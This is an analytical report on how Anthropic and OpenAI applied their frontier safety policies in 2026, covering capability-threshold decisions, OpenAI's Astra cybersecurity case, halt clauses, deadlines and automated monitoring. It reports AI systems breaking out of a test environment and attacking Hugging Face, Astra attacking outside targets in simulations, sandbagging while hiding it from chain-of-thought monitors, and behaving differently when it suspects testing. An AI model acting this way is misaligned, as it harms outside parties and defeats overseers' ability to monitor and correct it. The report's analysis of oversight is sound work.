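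METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied heavily on evidence other than the survey. That evidence included METR's own tests and months of use without any credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's decision was probably right, but the survey did little to justify it.

### Sabotage reports as a substitute

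Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that the model's margin below the threshold was unclear. On 10 February 2026, the day it published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic's decision to keep the lower classification for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the policy's precautionary default, because Anthropic couldn't say how far below the threshold the model was. The decision had less practical effect than it might seem, because Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security and Anthropic had prepared the required sabotage report. Anthropic compared its approach to its handling of Opus 4, but in that case it had accepted the stronger classification along with the safeguards.

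It is much easier to tell whether a new model is better than Opus 4.5 than whether it could replace a researcher. With the substitute, Anthropic therefore couldn't avoid writing a report by resolving uncertainty about the harder question in its own favor. Deciding whether a model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5 still requires some judgment.

A sabotage report covers only part of the danger. Anthropic was also worried that automated research could speed up AI progress until its methods for assessing and controlling risk no longer worked. Even a convincing argument that a model won't sabotage anything doesn't address this risk. METR added that progress could speed up dramatically before AI could fully replace researchers, for instance if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

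Mowshowitz was harsher about the process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought its system for making the decision had "broken down" and now relied on subjective impressions. He thought every other developer's system was worse.

### Doubt at the higher biology threshold

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its higher biology threshold, which at the time covered models that could bring a second-tier state weapons programme up to first-tier level. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was considerably more helpful than earlier models. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the same kind of trial, but it was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks in a set.

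Anthropic decided that both models were below the threshold, mainly because the laboratory procedures people wrote with the models' help still contained critical errors and wouldn't have worked. However, it found each decision "less clear" than it would have liked. It knew little about what state weapons programmes can already do, partly because much of that information is restricted, so it had trouble judging how much real danger the test scores indicated.

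The critical errors are good evidence, but Anthropic had responded differently to similar evidence before. In the planning trial for Opus 4, every participant's plan contained critical failures, yet Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the two thresholds cover different users and tasks. But it suggests that users' errors alone aren't enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

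The doubts continued after Anthropic redefined the threshold. In November 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the new threshold, and Mowshowitz asked what result would have put the model above it. If Anthropic doesn't specify such a result before testing, outsiders can judge its reasoning only after it has made its decision.

### Severe harm or available safeguards?

One explanation for these decisions is that developers are most cautious where the possible harm is worst. Another is that they are cautious where they already have safeguards that are easy to apply. The table compares the cases up to February 2026, when both companies' policies still tied each threshold to required safeguards.

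| Model | Threshold | Decision | Were the required safeguards available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Lower biology | Treated as crossed | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Treated as crossed | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, public release | High in cybersecurity | Treated as crossed | Yes, with known weaknesses |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, internal use | High in cybersecurity | Internal safeguards judged not to be required | No |
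| Claude Opus 4.5 | AI research | Judged not crossed | Security yes, but no full sabotage report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Judged not crossed | Yes, including a sabotage report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Higher biology | Judged not crossed | No, Anthropic hadn't fully defined them |

The first explanation fits Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent well, since a biological attack could kill a very large number of people. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic was less cautious about the higher biology threshold. Helping a state build better biological weapons could do even more damage than helping an amateur, so a developer guided only by the size of the harm should have been at least as cautious there. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic had working safeguards for the lower threshold but not for the higher one.

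GPT-5.3-Codex also fits the second explanation better. OpenAI was cautious about the public release, for which it had spent months building safeguards, but interpreted its rules narrowly for internal use, where it lacked adequate safeguards. The model's hacking ability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the contrast. A difference in risk might explain it, because OpenAI trusts its staff more than it trusts the public. However, the internal safeguards were meant to protect against the model, not the staff.

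The AI research cases are harder to explain. Anthropic had what it needed to treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold but didn't, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. However, it did adopt the safeguards that were easy to adopt, and avoided only the classification. Accepting the classification could have drawn more attention to the next threshold, dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which required protection against theft by states. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff not to declare the highest thresholds crossed makes avoiding that attention a plausible motive, but no public evidence shows that it affected the decision on Opus 4.6.

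A third possible explanation is the strength of the evidence. Anthropic may have thought its models were more likely to have crossed the lower biology threshold than the higher one, which would be reasonable because the higher one is harder to meet. The companies didn't publish probabilities for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pattern comes from differences in the evidence and how much from differences in how burdensome caution would be.

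The two original explanations also overlap. Concern about severe harm probably helps determine which safeguards a company builds, and whether those safeguards are ready then affects how it classifies an uncertain model. Both companies started with safeguards for biology because they were especially worried about it, and OpenAI later did the same in cybersecurity. In November 2025, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wasn't yet High but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly, and by February 2026 it had safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

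The companies could still be acting in good faith. In the earlier calculation for Heron, the invented model, caution was the better choice when the chance of danger was above *C* / (*C* + *L*). That cut-off was about 2%, with a loss of 1 unit from unnecessary caution (*C*) and 50 from an unprotected dangerous release (*L*). If crossing a higher threshold would do ten times as much harm (*L* = 500), but the safeguards don't exist and waiting for them would multiply the developer's loss from caution by 100 (*C* = 100), the cut-off rises to about 17%. A developer that saw a 10% chance of danger in each case would then be cautious at the lower threshold and release the model at the higher one, even though the harm would be worse. However, the developer itself estimates the loss from waiting, and it has an interest in making that loss look large.

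### Decisions that never became public

The public record may exaggerate how much the availability of safeguards affects whether developers act cautiously. Suppose a developer has six models with uncertain abilities and safeguards for only three of them. It releases those three with the safeguards and holds back the others without announcing it. Outsiders would see only the three releases and might conclude that the developer is cautious only when it already has safeguards. It would have been cautious all six times, but outsiders would not see the three decisions that required more of it, where it had to forgo a release.

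Hidden decisions could also make developers look better than they are. A company might use a model internally for months without settling whether it had crossed a threshold, and publish a system card only when the answer was favorable. The accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check some of the claims. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that system's safety tests, points out that OpenAI didn't make clear whether it claimed to have High-level security controls, and that nobody outside the company could have disproved such a claim.

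The cases are also very few, and they aren't independent. OpenAI's decision on GPT-5 largely repeated its decision on ChatGPT agent, so counting the two as separate evidence of caution would be misleading. All of these classifications come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's alerts wouldn't be directly comparable, because an alert doesn't classify a model.

OpenAI's Astra was a better test in August 2026, because the model might have crossed a very dangerous threshold before OpenAI had worked out what safeguards to require.

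## OpenAI's Astra: a model that might have crossed the highest threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company had never placed a model at that level, and its policy described detailed safeguards only for the level below, High. It released Astra to the public 27 days later, after pausing some work on it, strengthening the safeguards and concluding that the model was Critical.

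### From the warning to the release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. It paused internal work on Astra unless that work met stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

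On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

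Astra's test results don't fully explain these pauses. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But in its 1 September account, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came after the warning about Astra.

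OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | Paused it until it complied; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Continued |
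| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Other research and work on products | Continued |

### How "cannot rule out" became "meets"

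A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find *zero-day* flaws (those a software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Part of the evidence came from automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

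OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and classified as High, succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. The original test gave full credit if any of five attempts worked, so the drop from 100% to 31.5% doesn't show how much Astra had memorised. The lower figure is still a better guide to how Astra handles flaws it hasn't seen. Astra found and used two zero-days during the second test.

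The expert-led assessments came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the official release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In a separate assessment, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain privileges that an ordinary user shouldn't have.

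Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra was a large improvement but found no clear proof that it had crossed the threshold. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. It also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

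OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and OpenAI withheld the names of its targets to protect systems that might still be vulnerable. Still, the definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only two such targets from its own expert assessments. The public evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra was much more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is less complete on whether Astra met every part of the definition. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the higher classification despite any remaining doubt.

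### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI identified two dangers that Astra's safeguards had to address: people using the model for attacks, and the model carrying out attacks nobody had asked for.

The most quotable evidence on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval for Astra was 88.4% to 94.4%, so the improvement was much too large to be chance. But the prompts were a fixed set that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and determined people can invent new attacks. The result is more convincing because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. Astra did worse on these cybersecurity prompts than on the biology and violence prompts in the same set of tests, where it refused between 94.7% and 98.3%.

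An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and getting one prohibited answer is much easier than carrying out a successful cyberattack. But a refusal rate that sounds high can still give limited protection against a persistent attacker.

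The figure also understates OpenAI's protection, because it measures the model without the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI normally applies. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security defenders. In a test of creating demonstration attacks, Astra completed 92% of tasks with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing these at release.

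Evidence on the model's own behaviour was more mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut that involved attacking systems outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in more than half of its runs, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra in simulations where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions.

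That uncertainty also weakens the reassuring results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

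OpenAI's second line of defence was a system that monitors Astra's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI pointed out that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was generally better at respecting restrictions. The company treated the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. But if Astra behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, the evidence for its alignment is weaker too.

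Most of these figures compare Astra with its predecessor, so they show improvement but not whether the improvement is enough. In the jailbreak tests, the share of attacks that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold drop. If each successful attack with Astra could do ten times as much damage, the expected harm would still roughly double.

To judge whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient, outsiders would need to know how well OpenAI required them to work. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company identifies this "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the system card gives test results without the thresholds. The card is a public summary of an internal safeguards report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release Astra. The group and the leadership may have applied a demanding standard, but outsiders can't check this.

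### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

Under the 2025 framework's halt clause, OpenAI must stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it, but sixteen days later it released Astra under the old version. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation. But the company was relying on a framework it had already found inadequate for the models it was building.

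OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate Critical standard before the release either. The closest thing is its 1 September post, where OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. These goals are reasonable, but the post doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail or how quickly staff must contain an attack. OpenAI may have had more precise requirements internally, since it restarted its large run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

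OpenAI can plausibly argue that it complied. The halt clause applies to the Critical threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached it. By the time it designated Astra as Critical, it had described the necessary safeguards and put them in place. On this view, the clause never required a halt, and the August pauses were extra caution. Even if the clause applied from 7 August, OpenAI named stricter controls that day and stopped the Astra work that didn't meet them.

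The argument that OpenAI did not comply rests on the clause's purpose, which is to prevent a company from developing a dangerous model further before it knows what safeguards the model needs. On 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements but had only started to implement them, and it was still checking that its safeguards worked. Some Astra training went ahead anyway, under the new requirements. OpenAI also restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing the Critical designation. If the clause takes effect only with a formal determination, a developer can avoid a halt by delaying the determination until it has specified the safeguards. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI delayed its determination for this reason, but its policy set no deadline for making one.

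A complete halt would also have set back safety. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and respect more restrictions, and this training is a form of development. A sensible clause would probably exempt it, but the 2025 text does not. A developer could, however, resume safety training as soon as it had specified the standard.

OpenAI's statements don't settle the matter. On 7 August, OpenAI described its new controls as a way to make sure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", which suggests that it never intended a complete halt. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI didn't mention the halt clause or explain when it thought it had met the clause's condition. It relied instead on the framework's separate requirement for safeguards during development.

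OpenAI's other policy document, the Frontier Governance Framework, supports the same conclusion. Its top cybersecurity tier has almost the same definition as Critical, but OpenAI can approve continued development of a covered model at that tier if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader who relied on this document would have expected a risk assessment rather than an automatic halt.

Journalists also described the duty differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, while Forlini wrote that it committed the company to pausing development. Outside commentators mostly judged whether slowing down was a good idea. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.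 Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. Neither addressed the halt clause in the comments Axios reported.

The public record therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied with the clause. It shows that OpenAI didn't stop all development of Astra, which would be a violation if the clause required a complete halt from 7 August. Whether it did depends on when the clause took effect and how detailed the specified safeguards had to be. OpenAI could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing its Critical standard and its adoption date.

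### Precaution before the safeguards were ready

In the earlier cases, Anthropic and OpenAI were most willing to treat a model whose risk was uncertain as dangerous when they already had safeguards for it. With Astra, OpenAI acted on an uncertain finding while important safeguards were unfinished, and accepted delays and extra computing costs. This is evidence that a developer can take precautions before all its safeguards are ready.

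OpenAI kept Astra under stricter controls for the 25 days between the warning and the firm finding. If it had waited for proof, staff could have continued training and testing a Critical model in less secure systems. OpenAI also accepted that its framework required safeguards for using Astra internally, a requirement it had interpreted narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

OpenAI could take precautions without treating Astra exactly like a confirmed Critical model. It paused the work that didn't meet its new controls and let the rest continue. This approach is useful when a developer can separate safer work from riskier work, but the developer also decides which work counts as safer.

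Several things made caution easier than it might be next time. OpenAI had been improving its cybersecurity safeguards since February, so it was adding to an existing system. The Hugging Face incident had already given it an urgent reason to secure its research systems. Freedman also argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and Axios listed several recent departures, including the head of safety systems. Because these factors coincided, nobody can tell how much of the slowdown the policy caused.

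Sam Altman gave a broader reason. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment, and he told another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A company worried about its models' behaviour might slow down even without a cybersecurity threshold.

The wait was also short, with OpenAI ready to release Astra in less than a month, whereas Karnofsky's case against Anthropic's old commitment concerned safeguards that might take years to build. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he named, had the final say on when the safeguards were good enough. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking alignment inside a company to affect how long such efforts last. Holding back a finished model for a year, while competitors released theirs and with no recent incident to explain the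 delay, would be a much harder test of OpenAI's policy.

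## Missed deadlines and missing sign-off: the rules and the record

OpenAI took 25 days between its warning about Astra and a firm finding, and no rule required it to be faster. Frontier safety policies contain time limits, but most apply to reports and reviews, not to the decision about whether a model is dangerous. Some are deadlines, which set a date by which the company should finish something. Others are gates, which stop the company from doing something, such as releasing a model, until it has completed a certain step. A missed deadline affects a model only if a gate requires the overdue step.

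### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's early deadlines were for tests. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The new deadline was harder to date precisely, because people could reasonably disagree about when a model had accumulated six months of improvements.

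Version 3.4, from July 2026, has no testing interval. It sets deadlines for documents instead.

| What Anthropic owes | When | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report | Every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| An analysis of a newly released model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has analysed | On release | Not specified |
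| An analysis of an internal model that it judges significantly riskier than those it has analysed | Within 30 days of that judgment | Not specified |
| External review of a Risk Report, where the policy requires it | Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | The Trust approves the choice of reviewers |

A new model could wait about seven months to be covered in a Risk Report, despite the six-month limit. Since July 2026, each report has covered Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date has to wait for the next report. The public would still have the model's system card, and a big enough jump in capability would call for a separate analysis. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at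 short notice. That is reasonable for a long document, but like the change in 2024, it loosened a deadline to improve the work.

External comments also arrive late in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers may receive it a week after that. If they take the full 30 days, their comments come out 37 days after the board received the report, and even longer after the executives approved it. The 30-day period is only a request, so Anthropic isn't in breach if a reviewer takes 60 days. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

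### If Anthropic misses a deadline or a signature

Version 3.4 has no clause on late Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes them on a separate schedule from its models, so an overdue report wouldn't stop it from releasing a new model.

Anthropic's policy relies on complaints and reviews. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they like, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and hears sooner if Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. In that case, the company "may" also tell the public. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but it doesn't promise to publish the result.

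A Risk Report that was two weeks late would probably not count as a material safety risk, but anyone could tell from the date that it was late. The 30-day period for analyzing an internal model starts with a finding that Anthropic makes privately, so outsiders can't tell whether an analysis is late, or even that one is due.

A missing sign-off can matter more than a missed deadline. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, so a major release without the officer's approval would be hard to reconcile with the policy. But the policy names no deputy and sets no time limit for either executive. If the officer resigned a week before the launch of Heron, the invented model from earlier, Anthropic would have to find a replacement, delay the launch, or decide that someone else could approve it. It isn't clear who would decide whether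 someone else could approve the launch, because the officer normally settles questions about what the policy means.

The approval rule is strictest when a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk. The board and the Trust must then also approve the report, and there is no exception if either refuses or fails to meet.

This rule has two weak points. Risk Reports cover models that are already public, so the Trust might reject the argument for a model months after its release, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw the model if it does. The rule also applies only if somebody judges that the comparison with competitors plays a *major* role. If the executives treat it as one consideration among several, their own approval is enough.

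### Urgent decisions, absences and overrides at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to run automated tests on a covered model before releasing it, but allows it to release a tested model without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

Appendix B of the framework, which contains the decision rules, sets no quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part) and no deadline for a recommendation. OpenAI gives the group's chair the power to make "any final decisions needed" for the group, so absences and disagreements needn't delay it. But a group meant to bring together different perspectives can end up giving the view of one person, whom OpenAI's leadership appoints. The appendix doesn't name a deputy for the chair.

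If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should work with the leadership on an immediate response. The framework doesn't define "urgently" in hours or days. It also doesn't require any protective step, such as suspending use of the model, while the group deliberates.

OpenAI can release a model without waiting for the board's approval, although the board can reverse the decision. If the board reversed the release of Heron after two weeks, OpenAI could take the model offline, but it couldn't undo what users had already done with it.

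Employees have some means of noticing a skipped step. OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary. If OpenAI released a model without a recommendation from the group, that record would have a gap. The public would see less, since OpenAI publishes its reasons for deploying a model but the framework doesn't specifically require it to disclose that its leadership bypassed or overruled the group.

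OpenAI's deadline for publishing safety findings is the model's release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement of the new policy, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The framework itself more loosely promises disclosures for "major deployments". Both leave OpenAI to decide which models qualify, so it has no deadline for a model it doesn't consider frontier or major.

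According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These reviews may or may not lead to new reports.

### OpenAI's 30-minute default

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a rule with a short deadline and a fixed outcome if staff miss it. The rule applies to what a model is doing at a given moment and relies on automated monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

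If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false.

The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue the activity. If the safety team suspects that the model did something dangerous and the research team doesn't, they haven't determined anything conclusively, so the activity should stop. Anthropic's old default for capability findings was similar but had no time limit.

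The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all tool use. The company also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so about an hour could pass before anyone stops the model. That might be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, since Astra needed 29 hours to break into a test browser. It could be too slow to stop a model from copying a file to an outside server, which may take minutes.

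Such a strict rule is practical because the pauses can be short, whereas holding back a finished model for months would be far more disruptive. Suppose the system sends 40 top-priority alerts in a month, and 2 of them are real. Staff clear 30 of the 38 false alarms in time, so they pause 10 activities, 8 of them unnecessarily. If each unnecessary pause lasts three hours, OpenAI loses 24 hours of work across eight activities and interrupts two real violations.

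OpenAI didn't explain what would happen under the August rule if nobody answered the page, or who could end a pause and on what evidence. The rule also does nothing about activity that the monitors miss. As Forlini reported, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

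Under OpenAI's 28 September guidelines for safety cases, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI described more automatic controls in November. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't limit how long people take to decide whether to give the order.

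### Could a whole model have a timed default?

OpenAI had no comparable deadline for its decision about Astra. After its warning on 7 August, it could have taken any length of time to reach a firm finding.

A half-hour limit would make no sense for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An alert concerns one event that staff can check in the logs, but a threshold decision requires judging what the model could do for many different people in many situations, and the evidence may take months to gather or never become clear.

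A timed default settles what happens if the evidence doesn't arrive in time. OpenAI could, for example, give its advisory group 30 days to reach a finding and treat the model as High if the group hadn't reached one by then. Heron's four-month laboratory trial would continue, but Heron would get the stronger safeguards after the first month and keep them unless the trial later cleared it.

The difficulty would be deciding when the 30 days begin. If they began when the advisory group ordered a deep dive, the group could put off the deadline by not ordering one. In the monitoring system, software starts the countdown, so no one has to decide to start it. The 30 days could likewise begin on the day a model first reaches one of the warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance for its automated tests.

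If the necessary safeguards didn't exist, the company would also be under pressure to declare the model safe on day 29.

### Reviews before training, staff use and release

By 18 November 2026, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. These reviews don't need deadlines, because a model stays at its current stage until the review is done.

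A gate between stages has less effect on what happens within a stage. A model can spend months in research, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a test environment. In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases to cover this earlier period, and it had introduced them by November.

The September guidelines give several people the power to stop a run. As 卜 describes the process, the training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment training, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring. Someone else then writes a "dissent report" on any weaknesses in the argument, with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can veto the run.

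This is a big change from the 2025 framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group can't block anything. The reviewers are all OpenAI executives, and most of those named are responsible for delivering research, but only one of them needs to object. The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews.

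An absent reviewer holds up a decision that requires their approval, but not one they can only veto. If Heron's training run needs approval from all three leaders, it has to wait while one of them is on holiday, whereas if each leader merely has the right to object, it can go ahead. A company that wants to be sure somebody has read the safety case needs to require signatures as well as allow vetoes.

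The guidelines still apply after a run has been approved. If OpenAI discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, it should immediately put into action a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Neither Anthropic's version 3.4 nor OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a minimum wait before staff can start using a new model. A fixed wait would give testers time to look for problems before anyone relied on the model or gave it access to important systems. It would also reverse the usual order at Anthropic, where internal use can come before risk analysis. The company's 30-day analysis follows a finding about a model that staff already use, and its Risk Reports cover internal deployments since the last report.

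The burden would depend on how often the company finishes a model. With a 14-day wait and a new model every two months, staff would be without their best model for 14 days out of every 60, or nearly a quarter of the time. Safety researchers would lose access too unless the rule exempted them, but a broad exemption for "safety work" could soon cover much of the company.

Deciding when a model counts as new is also hard. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and restarting the wait for each one would make ordinary work impossible. If the wait applied only to the final version, staff could spend those two weeks using a version saved a few days earlier that was nearly as capable.

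The biggest drawback of a fixed waiting period is that its length is arbitrary. Two weeks is more than enough for automated tests but far too short for a laboratory trial. If staff may use the model as soon as the period ends, regardless of the test results, the company can just wait for it to end. A waiting period would work better as a minimum, followed by a review that the model has to pass.

### What happened when dates slipped

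In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which is still the clearest case of a late assessment. It judged the risk to be minimal and didn't report any effect on a release.

Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls at the same time. Two were the missing prompting techniques and the problem with the safety buffer. The third was that it had replaced the tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better without changing its policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required. It responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing or clarifying the policy. It changed its practice only for the missing prompting techniques, by starting to track such gaps.

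The late round of tests would have been nearly three months early under the new six-month interval. A deadline puts little pressure on a company that can extend it after missing it. Still, the old interval may well have been too short, and the company deserves some credit for admitting that it was three days late.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance, before anyone could tell whether it had missed that deadline. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The change probably made little difference to Opus 4, because Anthropic still checked whether the model needed ASL-4. It had also added a higher biology threshold and split its AI research threshold in two on the day it dropped the promise. But outsiders no longer had a date by which to expect the tests for the next level.

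Some of Anthropic's commitments in 2026 had no deadline. It committed to writing sabotage reports but didn't specify when it would publish them, so the Opus 4.6 report couldn't count as late.

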